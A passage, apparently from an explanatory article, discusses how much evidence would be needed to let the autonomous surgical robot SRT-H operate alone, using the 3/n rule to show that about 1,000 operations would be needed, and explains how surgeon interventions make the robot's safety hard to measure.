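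None of the proposals would yet let a surgical robot like SRT-H operate on a patient by itself, and the evidence needed to justify that is much harder to collect than in Utah. If surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in 0.3% of operations, by the 3/*n* rule a robot would have to complete about 1,000 operations without causing one to show that it was no worse. A surgeon would have to stand by throughout, and whenever the surgeon stepped in, nobody could be sure whether the robot would have corrected itself. Researchers would probably underestimate the robot's safety if they counted every intervention as a failure, and would overestimate it if they counted none, since the results would partly reflect the surgeon's skill.
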